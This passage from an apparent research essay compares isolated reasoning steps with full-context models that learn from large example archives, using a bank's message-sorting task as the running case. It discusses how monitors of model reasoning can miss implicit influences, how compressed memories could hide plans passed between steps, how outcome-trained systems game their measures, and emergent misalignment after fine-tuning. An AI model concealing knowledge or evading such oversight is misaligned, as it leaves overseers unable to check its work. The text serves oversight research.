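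The other problem is that the forecasts would be only as good as those of a person who has read a few pages. Christiano points out that they wouldn't match those of someone who had spent years practising on D. The same gap separates an isolated step with a note from a full-context reasoner with the archive.

Barnes thinks the biggest difficulty with written instructions is that some knowledge may not fit into words at any reasonable length. It is probably far easier to teach someone a breed with pictures than with a description. She imagines a blind person who has to label photographs from written instructions alone. The instructions would have to explain how to go through the image pixel by pixel and calculate where the edges are before they could mention ears or tails. Protein folding might be even harder to explain, because people have no natural ability at it for the instructions to draw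 on.

Christiano proposes letting Z be enormous, for instance a library of facts and rules of thumb. No person reads all of it. Two models debate what Z implies about the case, and each quotes only the few passages that support its argument. If Z is too long to write out, another model can produce any part of it on request. An isolated step could then use a library as well as it could use a short note, provided the debaters find the right passages.

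He later became less confident. In the comments on his post, he wrote that a trained network's weights are already a condensed version of D, so Z would probably need to be about as large as the network to compete with it. He added that Z might also have to look a lot like those weights, and that the proposal might in some sense just restate the original problem. If he is right, a 2,000-token note is unlikely to replace everything a network learns from billions of examples. It is more likely to replace what a bank's archive teaches, because the note's reader already knows English and a good deal about cards and payments.

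Barnes describes a compromise in which Z is itself a neural network whose parts have written labels, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". People could then use the parts without knowing how each one works, as long as the labels are true. A network whose snow detector is labelled "husky" would do equally well on the old photographs, so people would have to notice that this detector doesn't respond to ears or fur. Barnes reports that a team at OpenAI learned a lot about dog breeds from a tool that shows what each neuron in an image network responds to. This is encouraging but anecdotal, and it concerns a subject that people are naturally good at.

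The commenter Charlie Steiner asked what would keep the knowledge in Z. The model that applies Z might itself learn facts about the data, and the readable guide would then no longer explain the answers. Christiano replied that this model learns only to predict what a person would say after reading Z. It never trains on the correct outputs, so training does not reward storing them. The bank would need the same precaution, because if an engineer fine-tuned the answering step on the archive's labels, nobody could tell from its accuracy whether the guide was any good.

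Another commenter asked why the workers shouldn't consult D directly whenever they need it. Christiano answered that they would still have to work out what to do with the data, at least as well as ordinary training does. If Z is much smaller than D, using Z also saves work, because the system draws the lessons from the archive once instead of for every query. The advantage of searching the archive, (c), is that the examples are still available when a guide turns out to have left something out.

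Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm. A later exposition, *Notes on Learning the Prior*, also treats it as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan.

### Translating without seeing the whole sentence

Christiano had encountered unwritten knowledge before, in an example from Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment. A person who has learned to translate by studying many pairs of English and French phrases may be able to use this knowledge only by translating, without being able to explain it. If so, nobody can break the task into smaller questions that together use everything the person knows.

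In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano accepts this and proposes to break such tasks down anyway. In his strictest design, no worker sees the whole sentence, and he expects the translations to get worse. After enough rounds of splitting, the system might know no French and have only advice like "Consult an English-to-French dictionary". He thinks this might be acceptable if the workers can learn from outside sources, including human experts, and store what they learn in a form as rich as anything a trained system would have.

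Dai asked how that would work. Christiano suggested converting the source text into a representation of its meaning, and then into the target language. Workers would ask whether a phrase is an idiom, which grammatical rule could have produced it, and how similar phrases are used in a database. As a test case, Dai chose a subtly ambiguous sentence about a school class in which some unruly pupils "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". It could mean that they never managed to sit still for longer, or only that they tended not to.

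Christiano sketched a procedure for finding the meaning:

1. Divide the sentence into two parts, in every possible way.
2. For each part, ask other workers for its most plausible meanings.
3. For each pair of meanings, ask what the two parts could mean together and how plausible that is.
4. Keep the most plausible results.

The full sentence has 20 words, so there are 19 places to divide it, and each part has to be divided again. If workers started from scratch every time, they would get about 1.2 billion questions about phrases. A system that saved its answers would need only 210, one for each run of neighbouring words. That number is manageable, but a saved answer can't take account of the rest of the sentence, which ambiguity often depends on. Christiano thought the less obvious reading might come up only if the workers searched a very large database or deliberately looked for nearby meanings.

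Dai also objected more broadly that translating this way requires an explicit command of linguistics, which may be harder for a machine to learn than translation itself. Programs had learned to translate from examples, but as far as he knew none had learned to do it by applying linguistics. If linguistics is harder to learn, a system made of isolated steps would lag behind ordinary ones even if it could eventually do everything they do. Christiano agreed that this restriction applies to his approach in general.

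They also discussed how such a system would learn from its mistakes. When a customer sends back a bad translation, training can adjust all of a neural network's weights a little in the right direction, but a tree of written questions has no obvious equivalent. William Saunders, another alignment researcher, proposed giving the workers a file of background knowledge and updating it after each complaint. The system could start from the corrected answer and trace the error back through the tree, finding at each point which smaller answer would have needed to be different. He compared this to how neural networks learn, and noted that each pass would take about as much work as the original translation.

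Dai doubted that the workers could tell which judgments caused a mistranslation. The system might pick the wrong one of two meanings because many small judgments about the context added up slightly wrongly. Each judgment might look reasonable to a worker who sees only a fragment and lacks the feel for the language that lets a human translator notice which one is off. Saunders conceded that if the workers' whole theory of language were wrong, fixing it midway might mean reinventing linguistics, but he thought feedback on the final translations could still help.

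The French example now matters mainly for the strictest designs, because language models learn French in training and even a very short prompt can hold a whole sentence. Models can also explain grammar, which weakens Dai's point about linguistics. But the argument still applies fully to knowledge that the model would have to get from the prompt, such as Kalamang or a bank's own labelling habits.

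### Writing a rule and using it

A written note can fail because the writer leaves out what matters or because the reader can't apply it. Two results described earlier partly separate these causes.

The Kalamang grammar was a note of this kind, and its explanations helped 2024 models very little. This supports Dai's view that an explicit description is a poor substitute for examples. But it is not a fair test of Christiano's scheme, in which Z would be whichever text works best for the people or models that use it. Nobody had selected the grammar's wording for how well it helped a reader translate.

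A written description of the layout helped some reasoning models a great deal with the hidden word grids of Lepori and colleagues. That description is short and complete, and applying it takes only a few moves, whereas translating a single sentence may require several grammar rules at once. But the researchers supplied the description, so the result doesn't show that a model could write a usable one.

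A note for the bank would probably fall somewhere between a grammar and a grid layout. "Use 'lost or stolen card' only if the customer no longer has the card" is a short rule that a fresh step can apply without having seen the archive. Other habits of the labellers may be hard to express without examples. Barnes suggests adding pictures to the dog guide for the same reason, and the bank's note could likewise put a few well-chosen messages next to each rule. A 2,000-token note is too small for that, but a 10,000-token note could hold three messages for each of the 77 labels and leave about 47 tokens per label for a written rule.

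## Can the learning be moved into weights or a compressed memory?

The learning can mostly be moved, at least for sorting messages and answering questions about documents. An isolated step doesn't have to read the examples if an engineer has trained the model on them, or has turned them into a stored memory that the step loads with its prompt. Fine-tuning on a large archive is usually more accurate than a prompt full of examples, although models can be worse at reasoning from facts they learned this way. Compressed memories can keep most of the benefit of a text in as little as a fiftieth of the working memory. Either way, the step's visible prompt stays short, but its answer depends partly on numbers that a reviewer can't read.

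### Fine-tuning against examples in the prompt

Bertsch and colleagues compared prompting with two kinds of fine-tuning on the 7-billion-weight Llama-2. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes them and trains a small correction. If W is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B might be a table of 4,096 by 8 numbers and A one of 8 by 4,096. Training then adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An operator can keep many such corrections on file and apply whichever one a task needs.

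With few examples, putting them in the prompt generally beat LoRA. On most datasets, LoRA never caught up with the long prompt, even when trained on more examples. Full fine-tuning gave the best results on most datasets, but only with far more examples than fit in the prompt. On Clinic-150, however, neither kind of fine-tuning ever beat prompting with the same number of examples. Clinic-150 has 151 labels, the most of any dataset in the study, and Bertsch and colleagues suggest that a classifier needs more data to tell more labels apart.

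Earlier studies generally found fine-tuning ahead, but they used other models and only 16 to 70 examples. So prompting doesn't always win when data is scarce. The result with plentiful data is more useful for isolated steps. A bank with 10,003 labelled messages has enough data for full fine-tuning to be a serious option.

### Training once or reading every time

A rough calculation shows how soon training uses less total compute than putting examples in every prompt. The full Banking-77 set has about 274,000 tokens. Suppose training goes through it five times and uses three times as much compute per token as reading, a common rule of thumb. Training then takes as much compute as reading 4.1 million tokens. A prompt with 1,000 examples has 27,400 tokens, so without caching, the bank would use that much compute after about 150 messages. With the full set in each prompt, it would do so after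 about 15 messages.

Caching removes most of the repeated reading, but the model still attends to all the stored examples for every token it processes. For this reason, Bertsch and colleagues say fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 when the cost per query matters most. They add that running several specialised models can cost more than running one general model with different prompts. The bank might need one model for sorting messages, another for spotting fraud and a third for drafting replies, each with few queries per hour.

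### Does knowledge in the weights generalize as well?

Sorting a new message is much like the task in the training data. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether a model can also draw new conclusions from what it has learned. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either through fine-tuning or in the prompt, then asked it multiple-choice questions.

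One dataset, from earlier work by other researchers, describes fictional celebrities. A training sentence might say that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*, and the test gives the description and asks which of four names matches it. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model got nearly all of these reversed questions right. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, although random guessing would get 25%. The training data included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always preferred one of those names.

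That is the most extreme result. Lampinen and colleagues also built a world of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, and described it in 2,200 short documents. The model might learn that "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony", and have to infer that gruds are rony. Putting the documents in the prompt worked moderately better than fine-tuning on them, both for reversals and for chains of this kind. Fine-tuning did better than chance even on reversals, perhaps because related facts in other documents pointed to the same answer. When the documents gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else about it, using the prompt helped very little.

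The researchers then used the prompt to improve the training data. They had a model rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also gave it the full training set and one document, and asked it to write out every inference it could draw. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences did about as well as the prompt on the celebrities, and in many cases better on the nonsense world. So a fine-tuned step can make up much of the difference, but only if a model has first worked through the material with all of it in context. That model's output is ordinary text, which people can check before it is used for training.

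A smaller experiment tested a procedure instead of facts. The model had to apply made-up rules resembling differentiation, such as turning bˣ into xᵇ and "sin" into "meep". With few examples, prompting worked better than fine-tuning. Adding more examples to the prompt made little difference, while fine-tuning kept improving with more. Bertsch and colleagues found a similar pattern in classification.

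These results all come from one family of models, which Google has since replaced. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, putting the full dataset in context did worse than plain fine-tuning on some tests, including the chains of inference. Nonsense words also seem to make learning from context harder. When the researchers gave the celebrities nonsense names, accuracy with the full dataset in context dropped considerably.

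At the bank, a model fine-tuned to label messages would probably label them well, but it might do badly if asked which complaints belong under "top up failed" or where two labels overlap. A model that reasons with all of the same archive in its context can answer such questions.

### Storing a text as internal states

For every token it reads, a model stores two lists of numbers at each layer, called a key and a value. Later tokens use the key to calculate the scores in the attention formula given earlier, and the value is the information they collect. The stored keys and values make up the KV cache, which is what an operator saves when caching a prompt.

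The small model Qwen3-4B stores 73,728 numbers per token in its cache (Zweiger, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*). At two bytes per number, the cache for the full Banking-77 set would take about 40 gigabytes, while the text takes about one megabyte. Researchers have therefore looked for a much shorter cache that has nearly the same effect on the model as the full one. An isolated step could load such a cache without receiving the text.

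### Cartridges and the Kalamang grammar

In *Cartridges*, a Stanford team led by Sabri Eyuboglu trained these short caches directly. The model's weights stay frozen, and training changes only the numbers in the cache. The method works as follows:

1. Cut the text into chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens.
2. Show the model one chunk at a time and have it write a question or request about the chunk, then a reply. The instructions are generic and never mention the subject.
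3. Start with the ordinary cache for the first part of the text, for instance its first 2,048 tokens.
4. Adjust that cache until the model, with only the cache and no chunk, predicts these conversations as it did with the chunk in its prompt.

Step 4 minimises

sum over all tokens of D(p_chunk ‖ p_cache)

where p_chunk is the model's set of probabilities for the next token with the chunk in view, p_cache is the same with only the trained cache, and D measures how far apart they are. D is zero when they are identical.

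Training on the conversations is essential. A cache trained only to predict the original text could reproduce a financial report almost perfectly in 107 times less memory than the full cache, but the model then answered other kinds of questions about the report badly. A Cartridge trained on the conversations matched the full text in the prompt while using on average 38.6 times less memory. The reduction ranged from about 10 times on a set of patient records to 100 times on research papers.

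For Kalamang, the team used the book's full source file, which is 484,000 tokens long, presumably because it includes formatting commands. The model, an 8-billion-weight Llama, can read only 128,000 tokens at once. Its Cartridge scored 11.0 chrF points higher than the same model with about the first 130,000 tokens of the book in its prompt. The Cartridge also matched the model's score when prompted with a 60,000-token excerpt that Tanzer and colleagues had prepared.

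No call in this process read more than about 4,000 tokens of the book. The learning built up across many short contexts, as in a chain of notes, but was stored in a cache instead of in words. The Cartridge matched only a modest standard, though. In the team's tests of different designs, Cartridges with 1,024 or 2,048 entries scored between 24 and 34 chrF into English, compared with 51.6 for Tanzer. It is unknown whether a Cartridge could hold everything a stronger model learns from the book.

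The team also stored the same texts as LoRA corrections. On Kalamang, a Cartridge of about 0.6 gigabytes scored 4.5 chrF points higher than a LoRA correction of the same size. The LoRA corrections also damaged unrelated abilities. At about one gigabyte, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell to 45.3% with LoRA but stayed above 54% with a Cartridge.

### Compressing in seconds

Training a Cartridge for the 8-billion-weight model takes about 30 minutes on eight high-end processors. Zweiger and colleagues replaced the training with a calculation called Attention Matching. The model reads the text and then repeats it, while a program records which stored tokens it attends to. The program keeps the most-used keys and discards the rest. If it keeps one key in fifty, each has to stand in for about fifty, so it gets a multiplier w, chosen so that the total attention stays about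 the same:

sum of exp(sⱼ) over all entries ≈ sum of wⱼ · exp(sⱼ) over the kept entries

Finally, the program recalculates the values of the kept entries so that the model gets nearly the same information as before. The last two steps only require solving equations. For a 60,000-token text and a 12-billion-weight model, the fastest version takes about 15 seconds on one processor and the most accurate takes about 12 minutes. *The KV-Surgeon* (2026) refines the selection by accounting for how well the remaining entries can make up for each deleted one.

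Zweiger and colleagues also compared these memories with written summaries. The table gives results for two versions of Qwen3-4B. The LongBench v2 column covers 47 questions that the model had earlier answered correctly with the document but incorrectly without it. The QASPER column measures word overlap between the model's answers about research papers and the reference answers, from 0 to 100.

| What the model has | LongBench v2 | QASPER |
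| --- | --- | --- |
| No text | 17.0 | 10.4 |
| Written summary, 5% of the length | 29.8 | 21.9 |
| Written summary, 10% of the length | 44.7 | 28.3 |
| Compressed cache, 1% of the entries | 61.7 | 33.8 |
| Compressed cache, 5% of the entries | 66.0 | 41.6 |
| Compressed cache, 10% of the entries | 70.2 | 42.8 |
| Whole text | 72.3 | 44.4 |

A cache with 1% of the entries beat a summary ten times as long. However, a cache entry holds far more data than a word does. The LongBench v2 documents average 42,000 tokens, so 1% is 420 entries, or about 62 megabytes, which is more than 300 times the size of the original text file. The method saves working memory while the model runs, but the comparison is therefore weak evidence of how short a good written note could be. The summaries were also written without knowledge of the questions, whereas a bank would know that its note is for sorting messages.

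Dense material is harder to compress. As compression increased, accuracy fell faster on the patient records than on other texts, and written summaries of the records did no better than having no records. At hundredfold compression, Cartridges did better on the records than Attention Matching.

### Compressing labelled examples

These tests used documents, while Khatri, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) worked on sets of examples in *Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning*. According to *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026), the most successful methods for encoding a text in a few learned tokens need training on that text. To avoid this, Khatri and colleagues trained a general compressor, MemCom, once. One copy of the model reads the examples, and a second copy collects information from the first at every layer and writes a fixed number of memory entries. The model that answers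 the queries stays unchanged.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for Mistral-7B, with about 6,000 tokens of examples compressed to 768 entries. HWU64 comes from the same source as the NLU dataset described earlier.

| Dataset | All examples | Compressed eightfold | Fewer examples, 768 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREC | 86.6 | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| TREC, finer labels | 82.7 | 79.8 | 68.6 |
| HWU64 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 72.5 |
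| Banking-77 | 83.5 | 75.4 | 54.1 |
| Clinic-150 | 87.1 | 82.4 | 69.8 |

Compression lowered scores by 3 to 8 points, much less than dropping examples did. But 768 tokens hold only about 28 Banking-77 examples, so the prompts in the last column can't show most of the 77 labels. Khatri and colleagues did not compare their memory with retrieved examples, which would be the natural choice for an isolated step. In tests by Bertsch and colleagues, the original Llama-2 reached 93.2% on Banking-77 with retrieved examples in a 4,000-token window. The models and prompt lengths differ, but on this kind of task a short prompt of retrieved examples may well beat a compressed memory, and people can also read the prompt.

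The method was also less reliable with a smaller model, Gemma2-2B. On HWU64, compressing the examples threefold lowered its accuracy from 77.7% to 53.8%, while cutting the uncompressed examples to a third as many tokens gave 65.0%. For summaries, factual questions and arithmetic, a few examples worked about as well as all of them, so the researchers saw little benefit from the extra examples for compression to preserve.

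Translation from rare languages got worse with MemCom in preliminary tests. Khatri and colleagues think the model needs the exact words for this task and that the compressor blurs them. The Kalamang Cartridge had less of this problem, perhaps because it was trained repeatedly on that one book. MemCom also compressed at most 6,000 tokens of examples, so these results don't show what it would lose on an archive of 274,000 tokens.

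### What a reviewer can still check

Suppose the bank loads a compressed archive into every step. Each prompt contains one customer message and perhaps an instruction, so it looks like arrangement (a), in which a step sees only its subquestion. But the answer also depends on thousands of messages that aren't in the prompt. Khatri and colleagues note that their memory entries don't necessarily translate into natural language. Attention Matching is slightly easier to inspect because a reviewer can see which original tokens supplied the keys, but the recalculated values also compensate for the tokens that the program removed.

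A reviewer can still read the original messages and, for a Cartridge, the conversations used in training. The reviewer can also put the original examples back in the prompt for a sample of queries and compare the answers. These checks show what went in and how the step behaves on the sample, but not everything the memory contains. With retrieval, the reviewer can read the 50 examples retrieved for a particular answer.

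When the bank fine-tunes a model on the archive or compresses the archive, the written record no longer contains everything the system has learned about the task. How much this weakens isolation depends on when the memory changes. If the bank prepares the memory once and every step loads the same copy, no step can use it to pass plans to another. Zweiger and colleagues also tried repeatedly compressing a model's own work while it solved competition mathematics problems, and in a preliminary test the model did about as well as before. A chain of steps that passes on a compressed cache of this kind is arrangement (d) with a note that nobody can read, which is the accumulated hidden state that Ought wanted to avoid.

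An operator can at least remove a stored cache or a LoRA correction, but *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) points out that training a prompt into the model's weights leaves nothing separate to swap out.

These methods all also need more work when the examples change. If the bank adds a label or finds 200 mislabelled messages, it can edit a searchable archive immediately, but a Cartridge or a fine-tuned model needs more training. MemCom needs only one more pass over the examples, though building the compressor took 80 to 160 billion tokens of training text. *Training Transformers for KV Cache Compressibility* (2026) describes another approach, in which a second network reads a long text and produces a LoRA correction for it, but that network still has to be run again after each change.

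Adding material may be easier than correcting it. Cartridges trained separate caches on two companies' annual reports and loaded them together without further training. The model then answered questions about the two companies better than it did with either cache alone. A bank might likewise add a cache for each month's new messages, though none of these studies tested this with labelled examples. A cache works only with the model that produced it, so a bank that changes models has to rebuild its caches from the original text.

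## What does isolation gain in safety, and at what cost?

Isolation lets people read all the information a step can use, and makes it harder for a bad influence to pass between steps unnoticed. In a 2023 experiment, a model's written reasoning became a better guide to its answers when it handled subquestions in separate contexts, but its accuracy fell by about four points. The experiment didn't involve learning from large sets of examples, where isolation should reduce accuracy more. If the loss is too large, developers will choose full-context reasoners and forgo the safety benefit. Some intermediate designs keep part of the safety of isolation and part of the performance of full context.

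### The case for isolation

A reviewer at the bank can read an isolated step's whole prompt. With 50 retrieved examples, the prompt is about 1,400 tokens long and takes about five minutes to read. The full archive is about 200,000 words long and would take about 14 hours. The reviewer would need to read it only once, because every query uses the same archive, but nobody could remember all of it while judging an answer.

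A short prompt also limits what a step can do. A step that decides whether a phrase is an idiom can't treat one customer worse than another, because it has no information about customers. If a step goes wrong, it can affect other steps only through text, which a person or a program can check before passing it on. In a full-context reasoner, one odd message can change how the model reads everything after it, and that change stays in the model's internal states.

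Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) describes this approach as "safety by construction". Ought argued that a system trained only on outcomes will eventually game whatever measure is used to judge them. People depend less on that measure if they understand each component's job and have good reason to expect the component to do it. Hidden aims are also more dangerous in a model that can conceal extensive knowledge, comparable to a branch of science that people can't follow. A model with little memory has less room to conceal such knowledge, while a prompt with thousands of examples gives it more room, at least until the call ends.

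In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a message that makes a worker stop cooperating. A clever argument might persuade a worker to sabotage the project, but it would persuade ten copies of that worker equally well, so adding copies doesn't help. Limiting workers to a small set of possible inputs does help, because people can search that set for attacks in advance. Ten people who each try a query every 30 seconds would get through about 2 million a year. Christiano feels fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ queries contains no attack, but quite unsafe assuming the same about a set of 10³⁰.

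For comparison, a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸ two-word phrases and 10²⁸ seven-word ones. Christiano gives likely queries more weight than unlikely ones, so ordinary sentences can be somewhat longer than these counts suggest and stay within the range where he feels safe, but a whole customer message may exceed it.

The same argument implies a conflict between security and learning, because it makes a step safer by giving it less information about the task. In Christiano's sense, a subquestion is simpler than the question it came from only if many different questions could have led to it. If each question has N subquestions, no single question may account for more than 1/(2N) of the cases in which a given subquestion comes up. With 16 subquestions the limit is 1/32, so each subquestion has to omit about five bits of information about the original question.

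Harmless steps can still add up to a harmful system. Christiano's example is a system that first infers what the user wants and then searches for the best action by those values. If the first answer is slightly wrong, the second step searches for the most effective way to pursue the wrong goal, though neither step looks suspicious by itself.

Short steps are also cheap to repeat, which helps against random errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks and over a million moves. Each call got the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. Several calls voted on every move until one option led by k votes. If each call is right with probability p and its errors are independent, the chance of getting all s moves right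 is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With p = 0.999 and a required lead of three votes, this gives a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle. With a single call per move, the chance would be practically zero. In the actual run, GPT-4.1 mini made every move correctly.

But every prompt contained the strategy, so the steps didn't need to learn anything. Voting cancels only the errors that calls make independently. If the bank's prompts leave out the distinction between "card not working" and "lost or stolen card", every call will tend to make the same mistake.

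### An experiment with separate contexts

Reviewers gain little from reading a model's reasoning if the answer came from something else. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether isolation helps. They used an early Anthropic model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. One asked whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. In the isolated version:

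1. The model read the whole question and wrote subquestions, such as when each band formed.
2. Fresh contexts answered the subquestions without the original question.
3. The model read the answers and, if necessary, wrote further subquestions.
4. A last context read the original question with all the subquestions and answers, and chose an option.

The researchers compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and with a version in which the model wrote and answered the subquestions in one context. To test faithfulness, they cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, or added a user remark suggesting a wrong answer.

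| Measure | Step by step | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that change after an inserted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Higher is better in the first three rows and lower in the last. Most of the change in the third row comes from writing subquestions, which raised the figure from 9.6% to 28.7% even in one context. The last row is better evidence for isolation. Subquestions in one context made the model more vulnerable to the wrong suggestion, and only separate contexts made it less vulnerable. A loss of 9.2 points remained, probably because the contexts that wrote the subquestions and chose the answer still contained the suggestion. In another test, where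 the right answer in every worked example was option A, the methods hardly differed.

Separate contexts lowered accuracy by four points, which left only a third of the gain from step-by-step reasoning over the 79.7% the model scored when it saw worked examples and answered without any reasoning. Accuracy fell on all four sets of questions, by 3.4 to 5.3 points. One visible cause was that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that were unanswerable without more context, then repeated them instead of rewording them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought further training might reduce the trade-off.

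The faithfulness measures also have a drawback. Although an answer that depends on the written reasoning is easier to check, any mistake in the reasoning carries over to the answer. The prompts drew on only 14 example questions, so the four-point loss is weak evidence about tasks that need thousands of examples.

### Later work on reasoning models

The 2023 model came before reasoning models, and researchers now distinguish several properties of a model's written reasoning. According to *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), reasoning can be visible without being faithful, and monitorability is a further property. Reasoning is monitorable if a person or program reading it can detect the behaviour they are looking for. A monitor can fail because the text lacks the necessary information, or because the monitor overlooks information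 that is there. Isolation shortens the text, which can help with the second problem but not the first.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a newer test of faithfulness. A second model reads a question and the first model's answer, then predicts how the first model will answer an altered version of the question. It predicts again after reading the first model's reasoning, and the improvement in its accuracy measures how informative the reasoning was. Inconsistency in the first model's answers limits how accurate the predictions can be. If the first model gives answer A to the altered question 60% of the time, no predictor can be right more than 60% of the time.

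Findings on monitoring models' reasoning are mixed. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) cites work in which leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable across a broad set of tests and had trouble controlling what they wrote in their reasoning when instructed to. Both results are encouraging for reviewers, but most attempts to break monitoring have used explicit influences, and monitoring can be less reliable when the influence is implicit. Faithfulness research covers implicit influences, such as a hint planted in a multiple-choice question, but mostly in narrow kinds of task. A large set of examples seems closer to an implicit influence, because nothing in the prompt states the labellers' habits.

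None of this work compares separate contexts with a shared one. The 2023 figures appear to be the most direct measurement of what isolation adds, and they may not hold for current models.

### Why learning from examples is hard to oversee

A reviewer can read an instruction the bank writes and object to it, but when the bank supplies 10,003 labelled messages instead, any rule the model infers stays in its internal states. For instance, the labellers may have treated polite and angry customers differently, and the model could copy that even though nobody wrote it down.

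Asking the model for its rule may not help. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that some models learn logical rules from examples about as well as people do. But they may be computing something that resembles the rule and has no simple description, or using a rule they can't put into words, as people sometimes do. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which compares stating rules with acting on them in text games, found that models that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently, with a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. The correlation compares rankings, so it doesn't measure how often models used the rule they stated. A model can also succeed by recalling similar examples, in which case it has no rule to state. Bertsch and colleagues found that models mostly look up relevant examples, which suggests that this is common in classification.

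A reviewer could then test which examples produced the answer by removing one at a time and rerunning the model. Doing this for the whole archive takes 10,003 runs and about 2.7 billion input tokens to explain one label. It may also find nothing, because the archive is redundant and another example can replace the one removed. Testing every pair of examples would take about 50 million runs.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) covers faster methods that estimate how much each part of a prompt contributed to a response. Reviewers can treat the parts with the highest scores as citations, which is most useful when the prompt is too long to read. At the bank, a reviewer might check the 20 highest-scoring messages. The scores would show that those messages mattered, but not what the model took from them.

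Large sets of examples can also teach a model conduct that its developer trained it to avoid, as Bertsch and colleagues note.

Fine-tuning an isolated step on the archive brings a related risk. Betley et al. (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on a narrow set of insecure code and found that they also gave malicious advice on other subjects. The effect disappeared when the training data gave a harmless reason for the code, such as teaching security. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that such spillover follows a fairly regular pattern:

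Φ⁻¹(rate outside the training domain) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(rate inside it)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The Qwen and Llama models tested shared roughly the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along that line, so it reduced the spillover mainly by weakening what the model learned. Training only the later layers lowered the slope for unsafe behaviour, so models misbehaved less elsewhere while still learning the narrow task well. These results come from fine-tuning and don't show that examples in a prompt have the same effect, but they suggest that a bank should test a fine-tuned step on more than sorting messages.

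### Would developers accept the cost?

Ought raised the main objection to its own approach. Developers can almost always do better on any single measure by training all parts of a system together to improve that measure. This training changes the parts until nobody can interpret them separately. In both computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole replaced the earlier structured ones.

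Full-context reasoners could displace isolated steps in the same way. A bank comparing two products will notice a five-point difference in accuracy at once, but it may not notice that one is easier to review until something goes wrong. Safety researchers could perfect isolated systems and still have little effect if hardly anyone uses them.

Isolation can also weaken oversight directly by limiting what the steps learn. *Towards formalizing universality* introduces a property called ascription universality, which a question-answering system has if it is better informed than any simpler computation. If a model has learned something from 10,000 examples and the group of isolated steps supervising it hasn't, the group may be unable to tell whether the model is using that knowledge well. It is an open question whether some reasoning works even though no team of people could understand it.

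Safer methods don't always perform worse. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that rewarding a model for each correct step, not just for the final answer, led to significantly better results in mathematics, even when judged only by final answers. This is evidence for supervising steps, not for isolating them. Short contexts are also cheaper to run, and search agents often match long-context models in tests. But those agents choose what to read and carry notes forward, so pressure to cut costs could lead to short contexts that aren't isolated.

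How strong the pressure is depends on the task. These are the main kinds at stake:

- For sorting requests to a bank or a digital assistant, the incentive to use a full-context reasoner is weak, because retrieval and fine-tuning recover most of the accuracy.
- In specialist image recognition, the incentive may be stronger. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept getting better at recognising skin diseases as it saw more examples, and a hospital might reasonably refuse to give that up.
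- Translating a language that is rare in training data is impossible for a step with no reference material. Retrieved sentences recover most of the score, but perhaps less of the meaning.
- Some work requires judgement that people pick up from many past cases, such as assessing insurance claims or following the conventions of a large software project. Isolation could cost most here, but there is little direct evidence.

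Ought cared most about a different group of tasks, including long-range forecasting, policy and alignment research. The outcomes of these tasks take years to arrive or never become clear, so developers have few correct answers to train on or put in a prompt. Isolating steps therefore loses less here. A model that sees the full context could still learn from expert judgements, such as several hundred past reviews of research proposals, but it would also copy the experts' mistakes.

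Developers could also accept the drawbacks of isolation only where the stakes are high. *Measuring and improving the faithfulness of model-generated reasoning* similarly suggests using a smaller model for high-stakes actions if the reasoning of large models isn't faithful enough for oversight to work, provided the smaller model is still capable enough. The bank could sort messages with a full-context reasoner and use isolated steps to decide whether to close an account. Ought expected people to switch to the alternative for the most important uses once early advanced systems caused trouble, but only if someone had already made it good enough. It also thought that laws on algorithmic transparency might help.

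### Designs in between

Logged retrieval is arrangement (b), in which another step chooses the passages, plus a record of every choice. A reviewer can read the 50 examples behind an answer, and can recompute a BM25 ranking because the formula is simple. But the reviewer won't see that an important counterexample was left out unless the log also lists the next 50 messages in the ranking or the reviewer searches the archive. If the ranker is a neural network, the reviewer also can't see why it ranked the messages as it did.

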